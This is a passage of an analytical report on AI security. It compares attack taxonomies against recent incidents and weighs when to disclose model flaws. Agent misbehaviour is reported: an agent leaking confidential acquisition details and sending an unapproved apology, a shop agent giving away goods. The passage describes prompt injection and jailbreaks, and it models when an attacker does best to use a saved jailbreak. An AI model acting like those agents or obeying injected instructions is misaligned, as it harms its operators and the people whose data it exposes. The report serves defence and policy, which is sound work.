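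MITRE added 28 methods in two months because it had more help and was catching up on agents, probably not because attackers had invented that many in that time. The September release added techniques that MITRE developed with Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, and renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" as "AI Agent Tool Invocation". Zenity counts 14 new entries and says they came from its own research and other published work, so even the newest part of ATLAS relies partly on research rather than recorded attacks.

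The September release also introduced a grade for the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible" means the technique worked in research, "demonstrated" means it worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" means a real attacker used it in an incident. MITRE has since moved to monthly releases, as Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. Between June 2021 and October 2025, updates came about every three months on average, with gaps of up to seven months.

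OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, released its first top ten list of risks for applications built on language models in August 2023. The November 2024 revision kept prompt injection first but dropped model theft and insecure plug-ins as separate headings. In December 2025, OWASP released a list for agents, with headings such as hijacked goals, misused tools and rogue agents. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) credits the language-model list with highlighting weaknesses in applications, but criticises it for neglecting other kinds of machine learning.

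Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. It appeared in OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications 11 months later, and in NIST's guide to adversarial machine learning after 16 months. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which covers cybersecurity, still doesn't include the term.

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) quotes the April 2021 draft of that article, which named three things to guard against:

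- data poisoning, or tampering with the training data
- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err
- model flaws

The final law kept all three. It added confidentiality attacks and model poisoning, which means tampering with the pre-trained parts a developer builds on. It also required providers to detect, respond to and resolve attacks, while the draft had required them only to prevent and control attacks.

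Article 15 will apply to some high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to others from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. By the first date, the core of its list of attacks will be more than six and a half years old. The research behind the list is older, since the paper usually credited with discovering adversarial examples in deep neural networks dates from 2014.

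### The gap between academic and real attackers

Much of the early research asked how little someone has to change an image before a classifier gets it wrong. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, express the problem roughly like this:

δ\*(x) = max d_out(f(x), f(x̃)), over all x̃ with d_in(x, x̃) ≤ ε

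Here f is the model, x is the original image and x̃ is the altered one. The formula describes the alteration that changes the model's output most (d_out) while changing the image by no more than ε (d_in). For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, no pixel may change by more than 8, and a person would hardly notice.

Researchers usually also gave the attacker white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model. This access lets an attacker compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input would affect the output.

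A real attacker is unlikely to work under these conditions. Someone trying to get past a bank's fraud detector doesn't have its parameters, and can change the input as much as they like as long as the payment still goes through. Apruzzese and colleagues write that "real attackers don't compute gradients." *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify any attacker who had used gradients in the real world.

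*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) likewise argues that the most practical attacks on systems that watch networks for intruders are simple changes that require no knowledge of the model. The missing evidence isn't conclusive, because a victim can rarely tell how an attacker chose an input. But *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which draws on security tests of deployed systems, also found that attackers had methods other than adversarial examples.

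People can sometimes get an AI agent to act against its operator's interests just by asking. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine in its office, and employees got steep discounts by requesting them. A later version at the Wall Street Journal lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

Taxonomies can hide this gap by listing laboratory attacks beside crimes. NIST's introduction, for instance, mentions "well-known cases" of altered images that made cars swerve into the wrong lane and caused stop signs to be misread as speed limit signs, but those were researchers' demonstrations. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases mainly from ATLAS. One of its categories covers attacks that academics carried out without malice, where it was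 unclear who would want to do the same in real life.

Some later writers have not kept the distinction. Vectra AI calls all 42 case studies in the November 2025 edition "real-world". *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the 26 threats it takes from ATLAS as coming from real-world incidents. MITRE's evidence grades should make this mistake easier to avoid.

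Such lists can also depend heavily on papers. Of the 93 threats that Foundjem and colleagues list, 55 came from the literature and only 12 from the AI Incident Database. They used ChatGPT to extract details from more than 300 articles, and their results misclassify GPT-2, a language model, as a convolutional network, a design used mainly for images. Anyone who reused that classification would repeat the error.

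### Other ways a list can mislead

A list written into law is hard to keep current. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the list in Article 15 of the EU AI Act is a poor fit for agents because it covers tampering at particular points, such as the training data or a single input. An attacker could instead steer an agent through a series of steps that each look harmless. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also identify legal shortcomings in Article 15.

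Lawmakers can change such a list. The 2026 amendment that postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems also banned some further uses of AI. Gardhouse and colleagues take account of that amendment and still quote the 2024 list of attacks, so lawmakers apparently did not use the opportunity to update it.

A taxonomy can also make a result about one old model look like a fact about AI in general. This mistake is already common in abstracts, and a class name such as "membership inference" (working out whether a particular record was in the training data) omits both the model and the date. ATLAS's grades do not solve this, because MITRE defines a technique as "realized" even if a criminal used it only once, and the technique could keep that grade long after every developer had blocked it.

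Some omissions reflect researchers' interests more than attackers' behavior. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) gives little space to classical adversarial attacks because earlier surveys already cover them. That is reasonable in an academic survey, but a security team using the survey as a checklist could conclude that these attacks are no longer a threat.

Taxonomies can also omit new attacks. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) compared its own list with ATLAS and NIST's 2025 guide and found no equivalent in either for adversarial fine-tuning, in which an attacker retrains a model for harmful purposes. This is a serious omission for anyone assessing an open-weight model, which any user can retrain.

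### Why the old classes are still useful

The best defence of taxonomies is that a class of attack can stay relevant after every example in it is obsolete. Spammers who misspell words to get past a filter don't compute gradients or try to keep the change small, so the academic picture of evasion is a poor guide to how they work, but they are still carrying out evasion. NIST noted in 2025 that most industrial uses of AI were still predictive, so attacks on classifiers remain relevant to many companies.

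Schwinn and colleagues explain that researchers give the attacker full access in white-box tests because it allows the strongest attacks, and therefore the most accurate measure of a defence. A defence that works only while its design stays secret may fail once somebody works it out. But it is a mistake to treat these tests as forecasts of what attackers will do.

Broad wording can also cover attacks that nobody had named when lawmakers wrote it. For example, a web page with hidden instructions could count as an input "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) turns the AI Act's requirements into tests for language models, and for the cybersecurity requirement it focuses on jailbreaks and prompt injection. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) finds a general "vulnerability against cybersecurity-related attacks" in Article 15, alongside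 data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial inputs.

This flexibility can leave gaps in testing. A sticker on a road sign and a sentence hidden in an email are both adversarial inputs, but they need different tests and defences. A supplier told only to resist adversarial inputs could test for one and miss the other. More detailed guidance can fill the gap without a new law. The European standards body ETSI published an AI cybersecurity standard in 2025, which *Auto-ART* (2026) describes as 13 principles covering five stages of a system's life.

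ATLAS is now harder to criticise as a slow taxonomy. In February 2026, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) used ATLAS techniques to classify behaviour seen in its investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. It also looked for the steps attackers depend on most, where a defence would help most. MITRE plans to use the same rapid process for other major AI security events.

A common vocabulary helps even if it has gaps. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) found that without one, teams often overlooked security risks or treated them as a box-ticking exercise. NIST's index gives each attack a number, so a buyer and a supplier can at least be sure they mean the same one. But nobody has measured how much a common vocabulary affects security, and teams can treat ATLAS as a box-ticking exercise too.

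### A test on six events from 2025 and 2026

Gardhouse and colleagues describe three of the six events in the table, all three from 2025. The others are the Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026, a breach that MITRE added to ATT&CK in October 2026, and OpenAI's published cases of misbehaving agents, which count as one event because they raise the same question.

"Yes" means the taxonomy has a class for the main thing that went wrong. "Partly" means it covers one step, and "loosely" means only a broad phrase fits. These scores are judgements, and someone else might score a few cells differently.

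| Event | NIST, both editions | ATLAS, 2021 | ATLAS, late 2025 | OWASP, 2023 and later | Article 15(5), draft and final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions on a website make Google's Antigravity agent steal passwords and code | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Loosely |
| Amazon researchers jailbreak Claude Fable 5 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Loosely |
| A group, probably backed by the Chinese state, uses Claude agents for espionage | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
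| Attackers use AI in a breach of Mexican government systems | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| A start-up's agent reveals confidential details of a possible acquisition | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's agents misbehave with no outside attacker | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The answer is a clear "yes" in six of 24 pairings for the older editions and in eight for the newer ones. All of the improvement comes from ATLAS, whose first edition appeared before anyone had coined the term "prompt injection". NIST's newer edition covers agents in more detail, but the January 2024 edition could already classify the same two events.

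In the espionage and the Mexican breach, attackers used AI against ordinary computer systems. Taxonomies of attacks on AI cover at most the step in which the attackers got a model to help despite its safeguards. MITRE records the Mexican breach in ATT&CK instead, and its *Updates* (2026) list new techniques there for attackers who use AI. A security team that consulted only ATLAS, even the latest edition, could therefore miss part of the threat.

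The cases in the last two rows are outside the taxonomies' scope. The start-up's agent found sensitive information, shared it with an outsider and then sent an apology that nobody had approved. NIST's guide excludes failures "outside the context of adversarial use", and ATLAS catalogues what adversaries do. Article 15(5) concerns "unauthorised third parties". More frequent updates would not cover these cases unless the organisations also changed what their taxonomies are for.

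OWASP does best here because its language-model list has included "excessive agency" since 2023. This category covers damage that a system does because it has more permissions or independence than it needs, whether an attacker or the model's own error triggers it. OWASP wrote its lists for people building applications, who have to prevent the damage either way.

Other parts of the AI Act cover some events that Article 15(5) does not. The European Commission's *Article 15* page summarises a separate duty to make high-risk systems resilient to errors and faults, which applies even when there is no attacker. Providers must also manage risks throughout a system's life. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU's voluntary code covers cyberattacks and loss of control.

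Gardhouse and colleagues still find gaps in Article 15. Its duty on errors relies mainly on measures such as backup systems and automatic shutdowns, which do little about an agent that pursues its goal in an unintended way. Many agents also don't count as high-risk, so the article may not apply to them.

None of the six events involved poisoned training data or a subtly altered image. This is weak evidence of how common those attacks are, because four of the six concern agents and the set is not a random sample. The Antigravity case may have been a demonstration, since Gardhouse and colleagues cite a security firm's report for it.

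### Two decisions that depend on the edition

Suppose the engineer responsible for Tansy, the invented library assistant, has ten days for security work. Tansy reads borrowers' reviews, can cancel late fees and recognises books from photos of their covers.

The 2021 edition of ATLAS has nothing about instructions hidden in text, so an engineer working from it might spend the ten days testing whether a slightly altered cover photo makes Tansy name the wrong book. The late 2025 edition has entries for prompt injection and for stealing data through an agent's tools. An engineer using that edition would probably require a librarian to approve every fee cancellation and limit which borrower records Tansy can open while it reads reviews.

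The second plan is better because a hidden instruction could cost the library money or expose somebody's records, while a misread cover is a nuisance. The engineer didn't need the latest list to choose it, since NIST's guide of January 2024 or OWASP's of August 2023 would have led to the same choice.

Suppose a policymaker is writing security tests for software that screens benefit claims, and the supplier built the software on an open-weight model downloaded from the internet. If the policymaker copies the attacks named in the April 2021 draft of Article 15, the supplier must test for tampered training data and adversarial examples, but neither specifically concerns the downloaded model. The final law also names model poisoning, so a policymaker working from it would also ask where the model came from and whether anyone had tampered with it.

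If the software starts reading claimants' letters, a letter could contain a hidden instruction to approve the claim. Neither version of Article 15 lists that attack, so an official who copied the article's list word for word would not require a test for it. An official who also used NIST's 2025 index would find the attack listed as indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.015, and could put that number in the contract without waiting for the EU to amend the law.

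### Documented and plausible harm

The taxonomies' gaps and errors are well documented. Article 15 does not mention prompt injection, and NIST's guide excludes failures without an attacker. Some later works do not clearly distinguish academic attacks from real incidents. There is also good evidence that AI systems cause harms that some taxonomies leave out, such as the start-up's leak.

It is plausible, but not established, that taxonomies have led defenders to prepare for the wrong attacks. No public account of the six events identifies a taxonomy as a cause, and no study seems to have traced a breach to this kind of mistake. A company may well have spent its security budget defending against altered images while leaving its email assistant open to hidden instructions. But it might have done the same without a taxonomy, because a supplier recommended it or because nobody there had heard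 of prompt injection.

Compliance with the AI Act cannot have caused this kind of harm, because Article 15 does not apply yet. But companies may already be preparing for it, and a checklist a supplier writes now could stay in use for years.

Taxonomies may also have less influence than either side assumes. The AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The database supports several taxonomies, but most reports contain only basic details and no taxonomy labels. If security teams use taxonomies as rarely, a taxonomy has little effect on their work, whether it is good or outdated.

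Researchers could test this by comparing the same organisations' security plans before and after a major taxonomy revision. ATLAS's late-2025 expansion would be a good place to start because it added so much on agents in a short time. If plans barely changed, the choice of edition probably matters less than the two invented cases suggest.

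## When does publishing a model flaw help, and when does it harm?

Publishing a flaw in a hosted AI model usually helps if the developer has had time to block it and the publication leaves out the working input. With open-weight models, no fix can reach every downloaded copy, so waiting to publish protects few people, and a published input stays useful to attackers for as long as anyone runs the model. Most of the reasoning about when to publish comes from ordinary software, and there is hardly any evidence that some of it applies to AI.

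### The argument for a disclosure window

The case for telling the developer first and publishing later rests on four premises:

1. The developer can fix the flaw.
2. The flaw stays secret while the developer works on it.
3. A deadline makes the fix arrive sooner.
4. Publication then lets other people defend themselves.

If the developer can't fix the flaw, delaying publication to wait for a fix is pointless. If the flaw leaks before publication, attackers can use it while its victims don't know it exists. If deadlines made no difference, or nobody outside the company could use the information, the finder might as well let the developer decide when to publish.

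The table gives a rough judgement of each premise in four cases.

| | Hosted model | Transferable flaw | Open-weight model | Product built around a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer can fix it | Usually, for the reported technique | Only if every affected developer acts | Only in new versions | Usually, if the vendor agrees it is a flaw |
| Secrecy holds | Unknown | Less likely, as more people must know | Unknown | Doubtful if AI tools can find it |
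| Deadline speeds the fix | Plausible | Plausible, but developers may finish months apart | Only for the next version or a host's filter | Best supported |
| Others can defend themselves | More for prompt injection than for jailbreaks | Yes, developers nobody told can test their models | Yes, if they run the model themselves | Yes, by updating or switching off a feature |

### Whether the developer can fix it

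Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. For hosted models, the few cases with public dates support this claim, if blocking the reported technique counts as a fix. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers of open-weight models can't make users adopt an update.

Secrecy about a jailbreak also achieves less when the model is open-weight. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Someone who can download one of those has little need for a jailbreak. This doesn't apply to prompt injection, where the target is a company or person running the model in good faith. Attackers can use a published injection for as long as the target keeps running that model.

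When a flaw transfers between models, one developer's fix leaves the other developers' users exposed. It is hard to say how common such flaws are. FAR.AI has found universal jailbreaks in models from all frontier developers, according to AI Frontiers' *Adam Gleave*, but that doesn't mean the same jailbreak worked on all of them. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) took the attacks that had beaten a defence around Alibaba's Qwen and tried each one once on Meta's Llama behind the same defence. Only 7 percent worked. More attempts or some rewording would probably have raised that figure, so anyone who finds a flaw needs to test it on other models before deciding whom to tell.

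A product flaw is often easy to fix in ordinary code, but the vendor must be willing to fix it. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on the open-source security mailing list oss-security, Dahlman (2026) quotes a reply about the programming tool Cursor, whose agent could read files without asking the user. The reply described this as the current behaviour "by design". A disclosure window is pointless when nobody is preparing a fix, but publication at least lets users decide whether to run the tool on a computer with confidential files.

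### Whether the flaw stays secret

Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, had started that discussion on 28 April. AI users were flooding the projects with reports, and maintainers were using AI services to write the fixes. Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone could find a bug that AI had found, and to stop keeping such bugs secret.

One of two worries was that secret reports could leak through training data. A maintainer might paste a report into a chatbot, the operator might train its next model on it, and a stranger might use that model to find the bug. This is conjecture for now, as nobody in the discussion gave an example of it happening. Stanley reported the next day that, according to colleagues, new data took about six months to reach public models, twice as long as the projects' 90-day maximum embargo. In some business contracts,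 operators also promise to keep one customer's data from reaching another.

There is evidence for the other worry, rediscovery. Lang (2026), of the software company Red Hat, reported that independent groups using AI had sent in the same bug while it was still under embargo. Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs reported to Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, were reported more than once.

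Another paper titled *SoK*, on AI in software vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), cites an older estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7 percent of privately held zero-days a year, or 1.4 percent in 90 days at a constant rate. The Samba figure isn't directly comparable, because it covers no fixed period and is one person's impression. But the gap is so wide that rediscovery has very likely become more common, at least for bugs that AI can find.

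One participant, posting as ROI AI, had seen little evidence of duplicates after sending about a dozen reports to one project. Bachmeyer (2026) replied that many maintainers no longer answer invalid AI-generated reports, so a lack of response would not prove that a report was unique.

The participants disagreed more about what to do. Bachmeyer wanted maintainers to refuse embargoes for AI-found bugs, since secrecy slows the fix and an attacker may have found the same bug with the same tool. Dahlman thought the decision should depend on the cost of the search, because a bug that a small model found on a desktop computer is much easier to rediscover than one that took tens of thousands of dollars of computing. Dahlman also doubted that dropping embargoes would speed up fixes, because every public alarm interrupts the people writing them. Bagnall added that AI makes it easier to turn a patch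 into an attack, so it is more important for everyone to patch at the same time.

Stanley decided to avoid unnecessary embargoes and to be careful with public AI services during any embargo. The Linux kernel's developers went further. On 6 May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed a rule that any security bug found by AI is public. Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer, replied in *Documentation* (Tarreau, 2026) that this would help the security team a lot, though he had a reservation. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* now tells people to treat AI-found bugs as public because several researchers tend to report them at once, "often on the same day". It still asks them not to publish the reproducer (the code or instructions that trigger the bug). According to Coopersmith (2026), three projects that make internet address software seem to be thinking along similar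 lines.

All of this evidence comes from people who reported bugs, so it doesn't show how often criminals find the same ones. It also concerns software, not models, and no published study seems to have measured how often people rediscover a jailbreak. Automated jailbreak tools may well lead different users to similar jailbreaks. But a group can sometimes keep a jailbreak to itself for months, as one did on Discord in 2023.

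A transferable flaw is harder to keep secret because more companies have to know about it. If each company had a hypothetical 2 percent chance of leaking it, independent of the others, telling 12 companies would create a 22 percent chance of at least one leak. Whatever the true rate is, the risk rises with the number of companies told.

### Whether a deadline speeds the fix

Evidence from software suggests that vendors work to disclosure deadlines, although there is no comparison group without a deadline. The Zero Day Initiative passes researchers' bug reports to vendors and gives them 120 days to fix each bug. Lbath and colleagues found that the median fix in its records took between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter was 148 days, but that figure covers only six weeks and 28 fixes.

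A deadline does little when nobody is available to fix the flaw. Maintainers had fixed 5 to 26 percent of the bugs that outside programmes sent them in bulk, compared with 58 to 94 percent of those in smaller sets of carefully chosen reports. The programmes differed in other ways too, so the method of reporting may not explain the whole gap.

There is almost no evidence for AI models. In the 2023 case in which ChatGPT revealed its training data, the earliest known observation of the original inputs failing came 37 days after the 90-day window closed. OpenAI may have acted because of the deadline, the publicity or something else. Anthropic fixed the Fable 5 jailbreak under a government order, which is much stronger pressure than a researcher's deadline.

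### What other people can do with the information

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain when publication favours attackers and when it favours defenders. Publication helps attackers little if they would have found the information anyway or can't use it. It helps defenders a lot if a good remedy exists and spreads easily. Software bugs usually meet both conditions.

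Their counterexample is a 2003 paper that showed how to work out the master key, which opens every door in a building, from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace each building's lock system, so many owners could do little with the warning.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. They were writing about tools such as text generators, so their conclusion may not apply to jailbreaks. A jailbreak of a hosted model is closer to a software bug, because the developer can block it centrally. A flaw in an open-weight model is harder to fix because every downloaded copy would need updating, which makes it more like a flaw in a physical lock.

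Whether publication helps also depends on who the flaw might hurt. A company that learns of a new prompt injection can restrict what its assistant is allowed to do or switch suppliers. If someone might use a jailbroken model to harm people, for example by making a weapon, those people can do almost nothing with the news of the jailbreak. The fourth premise is therefore much stronger for prompt injection than for dangerous jailbreaks, where publication helps mostly by putting pressure on the developer.

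The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites scholars who argue that openness exposes flaws in open-weight models and leads to faster patches. That is plausible for new versions and for companies that follow the news, but openness doesn't help someone who runs an old copy and never hears about the flaw.

### Security by obscurity

The usual argument for openness in security dates back to at least 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Security researchers now use the phrase "security by obscurity" for the mistake of relying on secrecy about how a system works.

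Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, ask what AI developers can learn from this tradition. They accept that hiding a design can slow attackers down, but object to making it the main protection. A flaw exists whether or not anyone has published an attack, so a criminal can still find it. Secrecy also prevents other designers from learning from the mistake. Hall and colleagues describe a broad consensus in security for telling the developer first and the public eventually, and don't conclude that researchers should publish everything immediately.

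Their main case study is anonymised data. Companies and public bodies used to release datasets, such as Netflix viewing histories, after removing people's names. Experts had warned that this was unsafe, but organisations took the risk seriously only after researchers had identified people in the released data. Organisations then became more cautious and researchers developed more precise ways to measure privacy, but nobody could take back the data that was already public.

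Hall and colleagues also describe where the comparison with AI breaks down:

- **Training data.** In ordinary software, the design is separate from the private data it handles. A model's behaviour depends on its training data, so openness about the model can expose private text.
- **Affected people.** If a model has memorised a document, the finder might need to tell the developer, the document's owner or the people it describes, and their interests may conflict.
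- **Side effects.** Improving privacy can make a model perform worse, and the trade-off is harder to judge than in most security work.
- **Measures.** Once developers know exactly how others will score a model, they can improve the score without improving the model. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security research.

Kerckhoffs assumed that somebody could build a system that stays safe when the enemy knows its design, but nobody has yet built a language model like that. Keeping a filter's workings secret may therefore give real protection against jailbreaks for a while, and publishing them could do more harm than publishing the design of a good cipher. Secrecy is still a poor main defence, since attackers can learn a lot by querying the model.

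### How much to publish

Someone who finds a flaw can publish the fact that it exists, its general kind, or an input that triggers it. Each of these helps different people, as the example of the invented library assistant shows.

| What the finder publishes | Example | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Under attack, Tansy 2 gives away the endings of novels | Buyers and regulators |
| General kind | The attack uses instructions hidden in readers' reviews | Other developers, and skilled attackers |
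| Working input | The exact text of the review | Unskilled attackers, and anyone checking the fix |

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. A general description of an attack is enough for a skilled attacker who had not thought of the idea. Publishing an input that works also helps people who could not have built the attack from a description.

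The Linux rule treats the bug as public but the reproducer as private. The industry group MLCommons took a similar approach with its jailbreak benchmark. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models and found that jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08 to 18.65 percent. They published each model's overall result and combined results for each broad kind of attack, but withheld the prompts and code. Because published results can't be taken back, they judged each release by the worst realistic harm rather than the most likely one.

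Maple and colleagues had a second reason for keeping the prompts secret. Developers could train their models on published prompts and raise their scores without making the models safer. But secrecy also prevents most readers from checking the results. Maple and colleagues reserve the full evidence for approved reviewers, and the only review they mention so far was by a member organisation, which is a weaker check than one by a complete outsider.

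They also withheld each model's results for particular types of harm, because they could not yet give proper margins of error. This is a good reason for restraint even when the information would not help attackers, since a wrong public claim that a model is weak can mislead buyers as badly as publishing nothing.

An input that exploits a flaw stays dangerous much longer on an open-weight model than on a hosted one with a good filter. Someone who finds a flaw in an open-weight model can therefore reasonably publish its existence and general type soon after warning the developer and the main hosts, but should rarely publish the input. The finder can share the input privately with people who need to test a defence, as *A Layered Input-Output Defense* does with its collection.

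### Whether new jailbreak papers teach anything

The AI security researcher Javier Rando argues that researchers learn little from most new jailbreak papers. Everyone in the field already knows that language models are vulnerable, and many papers only make a known technique work slightly better on models that were already easy to break. Researchers still test defences with one of the original automated attacks and mostly ignore its improved successors, which suggests that the improvements matter little.

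Rando would keep papers that reveal a new kind of weakness or break a defence that was supposed to be robust. By that standard, there is a good case for publishing the attacks in *A Layered Input-Output Defense*, because they were written against specific defences, while most public collections target undefended models. Rando acknowledges the objections that it is hard to judge the importance of your own work and that even minor papers train people who may later do something better.

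A more serious reply is that researchers aren't the only audience. A regulator or a company choosing a supplier may not know that a safeguard is weak, or may believe the developer's assurance that it has improved. The history of anonymised data supports this, since a few successful attacks achieved more than years of warnings had. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested four leading models under the same conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably, which buyers can use directly. Press coverage reported that the tests found 448 jailbreaks for Grok, 249 for Gemini, and none for the Claude and GPT models.

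This reply is a better argument for repeated testing than for new attack papers. In May 2026, testers found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A buyer could learn from that result that the safeguards were poor, without anyone having to invent a new attack. There seems to be no study of how often buyers act on such results.

### Attackers who save a jailbreak for later

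Public tests reveal only the jailbreaks that people are willing to use or report. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 blog post, suggests that some attackers may be saving better ones for stronger models. Developers can more easily discover and block a jailbreak once it has been used, so an attacker with a good one must choose when to use it.

If the jailbreak has a half-life of h months and AI capability doubles every d months, the expected value of waiting t months is

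V(t) = 2^(−t/h) × (1 + t/d)

The first part is the chance that the jailbreak still works. The second is how much more the attacker can do with a stronger model. A jailbreak that would earn $100 today would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The value peaks when the relative gain from waiting a little longer equals the relative loss:

1/(d + t) = ln 2 / h

The best wait is therefore h/ln 2 − d, or zero if that is negative. The post sets d at 4.3 months, based on an estimate by the evaluation group METR of the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete.

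| Half-life | Best wait | Chance it still works then | Expected value, if using it now is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | 100% | 1.0 |
| 4.6 months | 2.3 months | 70% | 1.09 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.22 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.90 |
| 60 months | 82 months | 39% | 7.8 |

With a half-life of a year, the attacker does best to wait about 13 months, which almost doubles the expected value. If the half-life is below about three months, waiting has no benefit. The 4.6-month row is based on the rough 140-day estimate for fixed prompts on GPT-3.5. In that case, waiting adds only 9 percent to the expected value, so even a small risk of arrest or of a rival using the jailbreak first would be a reason to act immediately.

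The results depend heavily on the assumption that each doubling adds the same amount of value, which could be wrong in either direction, according to the post. If the value itself doubled every 4.3 months, an attacker with a half-life longer than that would always gain by waiting longer, and one with a shorter half-life should never wait. If the value levelled off, the best wait would be shorter than in the table.

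The smooth survival curve is a bigger problem. Many of the old GPT-3.5 jailbreaks failed when OpenAI switched to a new version, and the attacker is waiting for just such a switch. The half-life should therefore be measured across model releases, but nobody has a good figure for that. An attacker who can use a jailbreak without the developer noticing also has no reason to choose between using it now and saving it for later.

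There is also no public evidence that anyone is stockpiling jailbreaks. According to the post, it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups do, by analogy with software exploits. If they do, current tests make safeguards look stronger than they are.

The model also supports reporting flaws privately first. If reports and fixes cut the half-life from 12 months to six, the attacker's best wait falls from 13 months to about four, and the attacker's expected value falls by about a third. The attack may come sooner, but against a weaker AI model. Announcing the flaw before the fix is ready would warn anyone saving the same jailbreak to use it while it still works. If a developer ignores private reports, a public announcement may be worth that risk, because otherwise the saved jailbreak could keep working on the next AI model too.

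## How should disclosure rules for model flaws change?

The main proposals would make flaws easier to report, give someone other than the developer a say in disputes, and limit how long flaws are kept secret. Few specify how long that limit should be or who should check the fix. For a hosted model, 30 days is probably enough to block a reported attack, and the finder could publish a general account sooner if a retest confirms the fix. Flaws that affect several developers need longer. For an open-weight model, there is no complete fix to wait for.

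### Deciding what counts as a flaw

If a software vendor rejects a bug report, the finder can usually only publish it and argue the case. Cattell and colleagues wanted a better option for AI, where such disputes are harder to settle. Even a good spam filter misses some messages, so one missed message proves little, but an easy way to get any message past the filter is a problem. A finder can also make a fair model look biased by picking unrepresentative examples.

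The proposed Coordinated Flaw Disclosure scheme relies on the model card, a public document that describes a model. The developer would state in the card what the system is for, with measurable targets where possible, and list the known problems it does not expect to solve within a year. A finder would submit inputs and outputs that contradict the card. The developer would check the examples and accept the report, reject it or ask for more data. If the report was rejected, the finder could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the developer's confidential data without showing it to the finder.

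Suppose the developer of Tansy, the invented library assistant, promises in Tansy's card that fewer than one plot summary in 1,000 gives away the ending. A finder submits 200 summaries, and five of them give away the ending. That rate is 2.5 percent, 25 times the limit. The developer replies that the finder chose novels with famous endings. The panel could then ask for the rate across all of Tansy's summaries and decide who is right.

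Developers write their own model cards, so a company could avoid reports by promising very little. Cattell and colleagues found the card for one Mistral model too sparse for their process. They propose a "common use" clause, under which flaws in a particular use would count once enough people used the model that way, even if the card never mentioned it. They don't specify how many people would be enough.

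The scheme also sets no time limit for appeals. Deciding whether a jailbreak violates the model card could easily take longer than building a filter against it, so the developer should block the attack while the panel decides. Cattell and colleagues planned to test the scheme with a panel of independent experts at the hacker conference DEF CON 32 in August 2024. Since then, no leading developer seems to have agreed to accept an outside panel's rulings on its models.

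### Sending one report to everyone affected

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, the 2025 proposal by Longpre and 33 co-authors, deals mainly with flaws that affect many developers at once. Anyone who finds a flaw would fill in a standard report listing the system, the relevant times, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. For bad outputs, the report would also state how often they appear.

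A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass on flaw reports. Stanford CRFM lists the possible recipients as data providers, developers, hosting services, app makers, government agencies and, after a delay, the public. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the delay and handle requests to extend it.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, explain how the center could find the right recipients by letting organisations subscribe to tags. Meta might follow "Llama 3.3", and a government agency might follow "Impacts: Cybersecurity". This would help with open-weight models, because a finder cannot know who has built products on one. But each extra subscriber could leak the report. For dangerous flaws, the center could first tell subscribers only that a report exists, then release the details to those who show they need them.

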